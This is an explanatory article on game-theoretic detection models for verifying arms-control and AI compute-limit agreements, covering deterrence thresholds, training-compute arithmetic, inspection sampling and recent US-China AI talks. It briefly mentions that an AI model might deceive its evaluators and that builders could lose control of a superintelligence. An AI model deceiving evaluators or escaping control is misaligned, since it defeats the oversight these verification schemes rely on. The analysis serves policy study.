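# Detection games for verifying arms control and limits on AI compute

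## What a detection game is and why compute is counted

A detection game is a mathematical model of an agreement between rivals who cannot trust each other to comply. Two states might agree to limit missiles, for example, or the computing power used to train AI models. Each would gain by secretly breaking the limit while the other kept to it, and each knows this about the other. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends heavily on the chance that the other side detects a secret violation in time to respond. Analysts of nuclear and conventional arms control developed these models. Researchers in AI governance have applied the same reasoning to limits on AI chips, data centres and training runs, although no treaty that limits computing power is known to be in force.

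### Two states and a limit

Game theory is the study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. The parties are called players, and here they are two states, A and B. Each has two moves, to comply with the limit or to cheat. Every combination of moves gives each player a payoff, a number that ranks how good the outcome is for that player. The numbers below are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

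| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 2 each, when both could have had 3. Mutual cheating, at the bottom right of the table, is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from 3 to 4 by cheating.

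Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate rooms, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. In arms control, the bottom right cell is a contested race, in which both sides openly build or advance. Signing a treaty does not change any of the payoffs in the table.

Whether AI fits this table is open to dispute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence, because many experts think it could cause catastrophe, including human extinction. A government that shared this fear would not value a secret lead at 4, since the lead might produce a system that nobody can control. Swapping the 3s and 4s makes mutual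 compliance a second equilibrium beside mutual cheating, because each state now does best by complying if its rival complies, though still by cheating if its rival cheats. Such states need reassurance more than deterrence. But neither can know the other's payoffs, and a state unsure which table its rival has in mind will want some means of checking in either case.

Checking matters because the payoff of 4 depends on secrecy. A gets it only while B is unaware of the violation and keeps complying. If B finds out in time, B stops complying too, and A gets 2 from the contested race. A can therefore comply for a certain 3, or cheat and get either 4 or 2. The odds depend on the detection probability *p*, which is the chance that B finds a secret violation early enough to respond. Cheating is the better gamble only when *p* is below a threshold, which is set by the two-stage arms race game, where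 B's response is the second stage. A violation that gains its advantage before the rival responds is called a breakout.

### Observing, proving, responding

The word "detection" is often used for three different events that can be years apart. A state observes a violation when a satellite, an inspector or an informant picks up something the violation produces. It proves the violation when it can show that no permitted activity explains what was observed. It responds when it acts to remove or offset the violator's gain.

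A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is the standard example. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and Krasnoyarsk is deep inland. US intelligence spotted the construction in 1983. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States disputed the Soviet explanation during those six years but stayed in the treaty.

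With AI, the gap between observation and proof could be wider still. A satellite image can show a large windowless building with its own substation, but lawful data centres look much the same. To prove that a training run inside the building exceeded a limit, the other side would need operating records or access to the machines. Once the run has finished and someone has copied the trained model elsewhere, closing the building no longer removes the advantage.

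A state can respond without proof. If it only suspects a violation, it can quietly restart its own programme, though it then risks responding to a false alarm, which is a signal of violation from a state that is complying. Proof matters most for persuading others, such as allies whose help a response requires. *p* measures whether the finding comes in time to be useful, so a violation that a state observes at once but can act on only after the run is over counts as a miss.

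### Why compute

Limiting what AI models can do would address people's worries about advanced AI most directly, but it would require intrusive tests that can fail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing access to the training process, and applying checkpoints once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that current Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a continuing role during development. This arrangement would ask more of rival states, because the evaluator would see much of what a rival would most like to know. A model might also deceive its evaluators, a risk that Zhao points out is already listed in a Chinese government framework on AI safety.

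The other ingredients of AI are even harder to count. People publish algorithms in papers and carry them in their heads. A trained model is a set of numerical parameters, called weights. Zhao notes that once other people have downloaded copies, the developer has little power to control or withdraw them.

Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that nobody can copy by downloading a file. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A register of chips could therefore start at a handful of factories. Large numbers of chips in use are also hard to hide because of the power they draw. Nvidia rates a server with eight of its H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s would need up to about 128 megawatts before cooling, supplied by a conspicuous grid connection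 or generators. This is why Scher and colleagues set their limits on training as thresholds of computation and would check them by tracking AI chips.

The supply chain is narrow today, but it may not stay that way. "China makes chips too," Trump said in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese demand for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, was weak because China is trying to build its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort. A register that began in Taiwan would miss chips made in Chinese factories.

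A second complication is that states can rent computing power abroad, so the chips on a state's territory are an imperfect guide to the compute it uses. In the same month, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. These rules are export controls, which the US imposes alone and China opposes. They show that a government can treat chips as a controllable good, but not that two governments would let each other count them.

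### The arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, while training compute is a total. Four factors give it:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

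Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

If 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40% utilisation, together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The inputs are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular run.

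An inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed in the manufacturer's specification, and use power records to help estimate the length of a run. Utilisation is the hardest factor in the formula to know from outside, but an inspector who knows the number of chips and the time can calculate an upper bound by assuming 100% utilisation. For the same cluster, that bound is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

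A violator can use fewer chips by running them for longer. A quarter of the cluster, 25,000 chips, reaches the same total in 360 days. The smaller site is easier to hide, but it has to stay hidden four times as long. The full cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and attaches duties to it. The Act regulates companies and does not cap anyone's compute, but an international limit at that level would leave a monitor very little time to detect a violation by a cluster of this size.

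Any agreement would also have to say what kind of operation it counts. The H100's figure of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the chip runs about twice as fast, so the total for the same 90 days also roughly doubles at equal utilisation. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 in the same number format counts as two.

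Compute remains an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and so does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three US government agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation on 8 September, a charge that Beijing calls groundless. A developer that distills another developer's model needs less training compute of its own, and a chip count would not show the difference.

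### Where the politics stands

None of the steps that Washington and Beijing announced in the autumn of 2026 includes monitoring of compute.

The first of them was an official AI dialogue, which Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had discussed in Beijing in May but not formalised. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that it had been set up. China's commerce ministry confirmed that a first session had taken place within the two countries' existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two presidents agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House added that the dialogue, named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November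 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to tell the other. A state secretly breaking a limit would be unlikely to report itself, so the channel does little to raise *p*. It could be more useful once one side has seen something it cannot explain. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts and agreed emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier direct lines between the two countries give only limited reason to expect this. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

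Bessent set out an agenda for the dialogue on 10 November. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) lists an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, ways of keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel, but not counting chips or checking training runs. No news outlet seems to have reported a separate second session by the end of November, but Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed there that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how it would work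 in practice. The rule would be hard to check in any case, because whether an officer or a program takes a decision is a matter of procedure inside a command system, with no factory or power line to watch.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports no details of what the guardrails would contain, when they would start or how they would be applied, and in Shenzhen that same week Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Zhao expects incident notification to be among the easier subjects and wider cooperation to remain difficult, because AI safety is tied to competition over chips and computing power. A limit on compute would restrict one of the things the two countries are competing for.

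Researchers have so far advanced verification further than governments have. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a research organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western scholars (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that another party can check, and discusses three approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Monitoring chips and data centres would fit most naturally under infrastructure, although the abstract does not mention compute. The paper describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. It could contribute to a negotiation but binds neither government.

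## The two-stage arms race game and its equilibria

Any verification method negotiators chose would have to make cheating not worth the risk. The two-stage arms race game shows how likely detection must be to achieve this. It also shows why two states might keep arming even then, since each complies only if it expects the other to.

### The two stages

Two states have agreed to a limit. In stage one, each either complies or arms in secret, without seeing the other's choice. If only one arms, the other detects it with probability *p*. In stage two, a state that has detected a violation may arm in response, which turns the outcome into a contested race. The basic game has no false alarms, so a complying state never sets off a response.

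Each state ends up with one of four payoffs:

- *T*, for a breakout that the rival does not answer
- *C*, for mutual restraint
- *R*, for a contested race
- *S*, for waiting while the rival arms

The game assumes the prisoner's dilemma ranking, *T* > *C* > *R* > *S* (4, 3, 2 and 1 in the earlier table). Here *R* stands for the race, although many textbooks use it for the "reward" of cooperating.

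Game theorists solve a game like this from the end. In stage two, a state that has detected a violation gets *R* if it responds and *S* if it waits, so under this ranking its threat to respond is credible. Both states can foresee that in stage one. A lone violator therefore gets *R* with probability *p* and *T* with probability 1 − *p*, while its rival gets *R* or *S* with the same probabilities. The two stages then fit into one table, with A's payoff first:

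| | B complies | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | C, C | pR + (1 − p)S, pR + (1 − p)T |
| **A arms** | pR + (1 − p)T, pR + (1 − p)S | R, R |

When *p* is 0, this is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

### How likely detection has to be

If B complies, A gets *C* by complying and a gamble between *R* and *T* by arming. Complying pays at least as well when

C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives p(T − R) ≥ T − C, and so

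p ≥ p* = (T − C) / (T − R)

This is the deterrence threshold. The numerator is the payoff from a successful breakout minus the payoff from restraint, and the denominator is the payoff from a successful breakout minus the payoff from a failed one. With payoffs of 4 for a successful breakout, 3 for restraint and 2 for a failed breakout, p* is 1/2.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in frontier AI development, builds the four payoffs from simpler parts. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the technology is worth 4. Mutual restraint and a contested race both leave each country with half of the control. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Then:

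- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A chance of timely detection of about one in three is enough because a successful breakout gains a country 0.7 over mutual restraint, while one that its rival detects in time leaves it 1.5 worse off.

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the game and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold p* would be about 0.54 with the same formulas. As the value of control increased further, p* would approach but never exceed 0.70, because a country that complies also keeps half of that control.

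A treaty that makes restraint safer can rely on less detection, because compliance is worth more. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries also match each other's safety research, and assumes that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under restraint from 10% to 6.8%. *C* rises to about 2.6 while *T* and *R* stay the same, so the threshold p* falls to about 0.27.

The two countries may also have different thresholds. Suppose the country ahead in AI would get 55% of the control under either a contested race or mutual restraint. Its p* is then 0.25. The follower, with 45%, has less to lose from a race and more to gain from a breakout, so its p* is about 0.38. If each country had a 30% chance of detecting the other's violation, the leader would comply and the follower would not with these payoffs, a difference negotiators would miss if they used the average of the two thresholds.

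At the deterrence threshold of *p* = 0.32, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, as Gan points out. A country complies only because the average result of the gamble is no better than restraint. A government that wanted to keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would need *p* above 0.9, nearly three times the threshold. The calculation also treats governments as risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. Deterring a government desperate enough to prefer a small chance of winning to a safe draw would take a higher *p*.

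### Restraint and racing as rival equilibria

Below p*, arming is dominant, meaning it is the better reply whatever the rival does. Above p*, complying is the better reply to a rival that complies, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But arming is still the better reply to a rival that arms, because *R* is greater than any mixture of *R* and *S*. Mutual arming therefore remains an equilibrium for every *p* below 1. Gan's more elaborate game has the same property, and he states that his result shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, not that countries will choose it.

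At *p* = 0.5 the payoffs from Gan's example are:

| | B complies | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.8, 2.1 |
| **A arms** | 2.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Neither country would switch its choice on its own, because its payoff would drop from 2.5 to 2.1 if they started in the top left cell and from 1.0 to 0.8 if they started in the bottom right. Both prefer the top left, but a country that isn't sure what its rival has chosen has to weigh the risks of each choice.

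Let *q* be the probability that A assigns to B's compliance. Complying gives A

qC + (1 − q)[pR + (1 − p)S]

and arming gives it

q[pR + (1 − p)T] + (1 − q)R

Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives the least confidence at which complying is worthwhile:

q* = (1 − p)(R − S) / [(1 − p)(R − S) + C − pR − (1 − p)T]

The term (1 − p)(R − S) is what A loses on average by complying when B arms. The remaining terms in the denominator, C − pR − (1 − p)T, are what A gains by complying when B complies. At p* this gain is zero, so q* is 1 and only complete confidence will do. As *p* rises the loss shrinks and the gain grows, and q* falls quickly:

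| p | Payoff of arming if the rival complies | Payoff of complying if the rival arms | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 0.60 | none: arming is dominant |
| 0.20 | 2.76 | 0.68 | none: arming is dominant |
| 0.32 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.42 | 2.28 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 2.10 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

In a symmetrical game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its move is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to make either move. Restraint becomes risk-dominant when q* falls below 1/2. Setting q* to 1/2 and solving for *p* gives (T − C + R − S)/(T − S), which is 1.1/2.6, or about 0.42. When *p* is between 0.32 and 0.42, mutual restraint is possible, but a country with no idea what its rival will do would arm. When *p* is 0.8, a country would comply even if it thought there was a 90% chance that its rival was arming.

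Detection makes a state's own cheating less attractive. It also reduces the trust that the state needs in its rival, because a state that detects a violation in time never ends up with *S*. The formula for p* doesn't capture this second effect, because it doesn't include *S*. Suppose that *S*, the payoff from waiting while the rival arms, were −2 instead of 0.6. The deterrence threshold would stay at 0.32, but at *p* = 0.5 the confidence needed would rise from one third to about 0.79, and restraint would be risk-dominant only for *p* above about 0.71. A state in that position might reject a treaty even though it would deter both sides from cheating.

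### A dilemma of temptation or of trust

That case matters for AI because some writers expect a breakout to be close to the worst outcome for the state left behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race to build artificial superintelligence, assuming that the first state to succeed gains a decisive military advantage. In its model, governments care most about survival and rank falling under an adversary's complete power as a worst case.

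Even so, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a state would rather not build superintelligence if it believed that its rival would not. They point to three dangers of building it. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed rival, that rival would have reason to attack before the project finished. A system this powerful would also be exceptionally dangerous if its builders lost control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would hold decisive power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race, and 0 for restraint while the rival builds. This is the same ranking as in the earlier table with its 3s and 4s swapped.

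When *T* is below *C*, p* is negative and the only issue is whether each state trusts the other to comply. With *p* at 0, q* is (1 − 0)/[(1 − 0) + (10 − 2)] = 1/9, so a state should comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above about 11%. Detection at *p* = 0.5 would lower that threshold to about 6%.

These payoffs favour restraint much more than another example in the same paper does. In that example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself. A government that minimises its chance of the worst case will build. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, so it would need 90% confidence that China was holding back, compared with 11% under the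 payoff table. The states in both examples fear superintelligence, but how much monitoring they would need depends on how each compares the danger of its own project with the danger of its rival's.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI competition. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows development, a country that pauses alone to do more of it loses ground immediately, while the danger from a misaligned system comes later. Each country therefore does as little safety work as it can get away with. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is largely about whether governments would act on a future danger. For a government that discounts the danger, *T* is greater than *C*, so it needs to be deterred however large the danger really is.

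Even a small doubt about which of these views a rival holds can start a race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly every possible player likes mutual restraint best but would arm if it expected its opponent to, and a few would arm regardless. Baliga and Sjöström find conditions under which the game nonetheless has only one equilibrium, in which an arms race is certain.

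The required confidence q* helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose that 5% of the rivals a state might face always arm, and that the values of q* among the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state can then be at most 95% confident that its rival will comply, so every state with a q* above 0.95 arms as well. This raises the share that arms to 9.75% and lowers the highest possible confidence to about 90%. States with a q* above that level then arm too, raising the share to 14.3%, and the process continues until everyone arms.

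Better detection could stop this chain at the first step if it brought every q* among the other 95% below one half, because a 95% chance of facing a state that complies would then be enough for all of them to comply. It might also lead some of the 5% to comply, since a higher level of detection may exceed the p* of a state that always arms at a lower level.

Talking can also help. When the share of players who always arm is small enough, Baliga and Sjöström find that letting the two sides exchange messages first allows an equilibrium in which a race is very unlikely. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't change anyone's payoffs or bind anyone to act. Much of what Washington and Beijing say in their AI dialogue would count as cheap talk. It could help the two governments coordinate on mutual restraint if both prefer it. It can't help if both have *T* above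 *C* and *p* is below p*, because each then does better by arming, whatever the other has promised.

### Other things a state can hide

In the two-stage game, the only hidden information is whether a state has armed, and the chance of discovering it is fixed. In other models of arming, something else is hidden or the second stage is different, and some of these models weaken the conclusion that states show more restraint when arming is more likely to be detected.

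Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, replace detection and response with bargaining. Two states start with no secrets, and each then invests in military capacity without revealing how much. They negotiate in a crisis and go to war if the negotiation fails. The states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their investments, even though this creates a risk of war.

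If a state's strength were perfectly predictable and always earned it the same settlement, the state could save money by secretly arming less and still collect the settlement. A rival that foresaw this would demand more, which would make arming worthwhile again, so neither a predictable build-up nor predictable restraint can last. In the detection game, two states that settle on restraint can be sure of each other's behaviour once *p* is high enough. But here the uncertainty comes from the states' own choices, so an inspectorate would be working against parties that both have a reason to stay unpredictable.

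Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show how inspections can encourage arming. Their game has a big power with advanced weapons and a small power without them. The two may first exchange messages. The small power then decides whether to invest in weapons, learns privately whether the investment succeeded, and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be someone who would never attack, someone who always would, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power seems unlikely to be armed.

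Suppose half of these leaders would never attack, 40% are opportunists and 10% would always attack. A small power that inspectors have shown to be unarmed faces a 50% risk of attack. If weapons would deter all the opportunists, acquiring them would cut the risk to 10%, so the small power has a strong reason to arm. Now suppose the leaders don't know whether the small power is armed, and this doubt deters all the opportunists. The risk is then 10% with or without weapons, so the small power has much less reason to pay for them. In the actual model, doubt deters only some of the opportunists, but it still weakens the reason to arm.

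Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned this way. According to a study cited by Baliga and Sjöström, he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to dispel others' doubts because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack.

Perfect inspections can make restraint harder to sustain in this game, whereas a higher *p* never does in the two-stage game. They lower *C* by removing the protection that a complying state gets from doubt about whether it is armed. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control centres on a related conflict between transparency and security. The big power gains nothing from ambiguity, however, if weapons are so expensive that even an exposed small power would not buy them. The model also describes a strong state that might attack a weak one, whereas the United States and China can already deter each other with nuclear weapons.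 It would apply to them more directly if proof that one had no hidden AI programme encouraged the other to press its advantage.

Poor detection can also harm states that comply. In *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013), the available response to a military build-up is preventive war. When investment in arms is perfectly transparent, the threat of war deters states from arming and peace holds. When investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to arm before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. A complying state therefore risks attack, which lowers *C* and raises p*, so weak monitoring increases the amount of monitoring needed.

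### Arms that accumulate

All these models treat arming as a single decision. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) models two states that build up arms over many rounds. In each round, both states decide simultaneously whether to add a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many units as the defender. A state can hide only the unit it is currently adding.

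If the states are patient enough and conquest is valuable enough, they build up together until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. With *a* units each, that requires

a + 1 < ma

so the stable level is the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, the states stop at one unit each, since one more would give an advantage of only two to one. If it needs twice as many they stop at two, and if it needs one and a half times as many they stop at three. When the smallest advantage is enough to win, they never stop.

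Fearon finds that the stable level of arms rises when states are worse at monitoring each other. If a state could add three units before its rival noticed, the condition with *m* = 2 would become a + 3 < 2a, and the stable level would rise from two units to four. Poor detection leaves a race as the only equilibrium in the two-stage game, but in Fearon's model the states can still stop peacefully at a higher, more expensive level of arms. This is because a large arsenal protects a state from buildups that its inspectors miss.

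A stricter limit on compute would need better detection, even though it leaves fewer permitted chips to monitor, because the same number of hidden chips would give a state a larger proportional advantage. Suppose that a state needed one and a half times its rival's computing power to gain a decisive advantage, and that it could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents. Under a limit of a million each, the hidden chips would raise its total by only 10%. Under a limit of 200,000 each, they would raise it by 50%, which is exactly enough.

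The analogy holds only if the advantage depends on the ratio between the two sides' stocks. If a single training run of a certain size could produce a decisive system, which is close to what Katzke and Futerman assume, a large permitted stock would protect nobody. Fearon's equilibria also depend only on current arms levels, so states in his model cannot support a lower limit by threatening to punish past cheating. If that threat were credible, an agreement might hold at levels where his model predicts more building.

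Monitoring can reveal how capable a state is, as well as whether it has broken a rule. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how uncertainty about capabilities and the decisiveness of a race affect risk. In their model, as Gan summarises it, countries already in a race choose how much safety to adopt under different assumptions about what they know of each other's capabilities. Information therefore affects how carefully countries race, whereas *p* in the detection game affects whether they race at all. An inspectorate that counted chips would supply both sorts of information, so we can't determine its full effect on safety from *p* alone.

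### Recent models of an AI race

Recent work on AI raises several problems that counting chips would not solve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concerns a leading state that may soon have a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival first decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, the leader obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival cannot observe the leader's willingness to hold back, and inspecting data centres would not reveal it. The leader therefore has to show it through costly signals, which are actions that a less restrained state would not find worth imitating.

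A violator may also defect openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce an agreement, and compares them with agreements that rely on verification alone. In its model, two states agree not to race, but either may later defect and restart the race. The most stable agreement gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Verification alone may look weaker on this measure, because participants could more easily defect all at once. The rival would detect an open defection immediately, but the defector could still gain a head start while the rival restarted its own programme, so a treaty that passed the test of p* could still be unstable by this measure.

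A response is also not always possible after a breakout. In a nuclear standoff, a state that survives a first strike can retaliate, and the more destructive nuclear war is, the more an attacker must gain to justify striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence has no credible second strike. In its model, the expected harm from a catastrophe does not affect the point at which a player deploys its system. If that is right, an agreement on AI could not rely on retaliation the way nuclear deterrence does. Deterrence would have to come entirely from findings that arrive before deployment, which are the only ones counted in *p*.

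None of these three models gives a value for *p*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) includes an explicit detection probability, but for secret nuclear weapons programmes rather than AI development. It compares the technology available for pursuing such a programme with the technology available for detecting it, and converts the comparison into a probability using a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. When the two technologies are equal, the chance of detection is 50%.

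That would be enough to deter cheating with Gan's payoffs, but the 50% is an assumption of the model. Under a real agreement, *p* would depend on what inspectors may visit, how often they go, and how reliably they recognise a violation.

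## How inspections produce a probability of detection

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so *p* depends first on the chance that they pick an item in violation. A violator who knows how the inspectors work can lower that chance by choosing where and when to cheat.

### Sampling from a list

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 1,000 racks, the cabinets that hold servers, and runs a forbidden training job on 20 of them. Inspectors pick racks at random, never the same one twice, and always recognise a violation when they look at one. The chance that the first rack is innocent is 980/1,000. If it is, 979 of the remaining 999 are innocent, so the chance for the second is 979/999, and so on. With *n* checks of *N* racks, *k* of them in violation, the chance of at least one finding is

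1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Nineteen checks give about a 32% probability of detection, which just reaches the threshold p* in Gan's example. Fifty checks give 64.5%, and reaching 90% takes 108. Each extra check adds less than the one before, because it helps only if all the others have missed.

The size of a data centre affects the probability of detection only if the number of racks in violation doesn't grow in proportion. If 2% of the racks are in violation, 50 checks find at least one about 64% of the time, whether there are 1,000 racks or 100,000. But a training run needs a certain amount of computing power regardless of the data centre's size, so it takes up a smaller share of the racks in a larger one. If 20 racks out of 10,000 were in violation, 50 checks would miss them all about 90% of the time.

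A violator could also use five racks instead of 20 and run them for four times as long. Fifty checks would then have only a 23% chance of finding one of the five. But if the inspectors returned three more times before the job finished, checking a fresh random sample each time, their overall chance would be 64%, almost the same as against 20 racks.

Real checks can miss violations. If an inspector recognises a violating rack only 60% of the time, 50 checks give about a 46% chance of detection, roughly the same as 30 perfect checks. If just one rack were in violation, checking all 1,000 would still give only a 60% chance of detecting it. Checking a rack again helps if the first check missed the violation by chance, but not if the violator has found a way to make the forbidden job look like a permitted one, because the same trick will work again.

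*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) examines a case with both small samples and imperfect checks. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no verification clause, and the paper considers how to find warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. Inspection spacecraft would aim a beam of high-energy photons at a satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would emit in response. Each inspection would have a 90% chance of recognising a warhead. In one design, inspecting every satellite within five years takes 69 spacecraft, and inspecting a random tenth takes 17. The smaller fleet has a 37% chance of finding at least one of five warheads, and the formula 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)^5 gives nearly the same figure. If there is only one warhead, the chance falls to 9%. Sampling therefore works better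 against a large training run, which needs many chips, than against a single hidden item that can do the damage alone.

All these figures assume that the list is complete. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation study, starts from the possibility that a violator will tamper with the population that inspectors sample. If the state in the example moved its 20 racks to a building it had not declared, inspectors could check every rack on the list and find no violation.

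### Combining methods

Inspectors can combine sampling with other methods. Suppose that random checks, power readings and informants would each reveal a violation 30% of the time. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they detect the violation about 66% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the total stays at 30%. The total is highest, at 90%, if each method catches only violations that the other two miss.

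A shared weakness can be hard to notice because each method may seem effective on its own. If half of all violators have a source inside the inspectorate and can defeat all three methods, and each method catches 60% of the other violators, then each method has an average success rate of 30%, but the three together catch only about 47%. Adding more methods with the same weakness could never raise the total above 50%, whereas closing the leak would raise it to about 94%.

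Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices that either intercept the data chips exchange or measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced considerably.

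The six layers may be less independent than they look. According to the paper, whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A state that staffed a secret run with a few committed people would weaken both layers. Both kinds of external device also need physically secured computers to analyse what they record. Multiplying the six failure rates together without accounting for links like these would probably overestimate *p*.

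### The least guarded route

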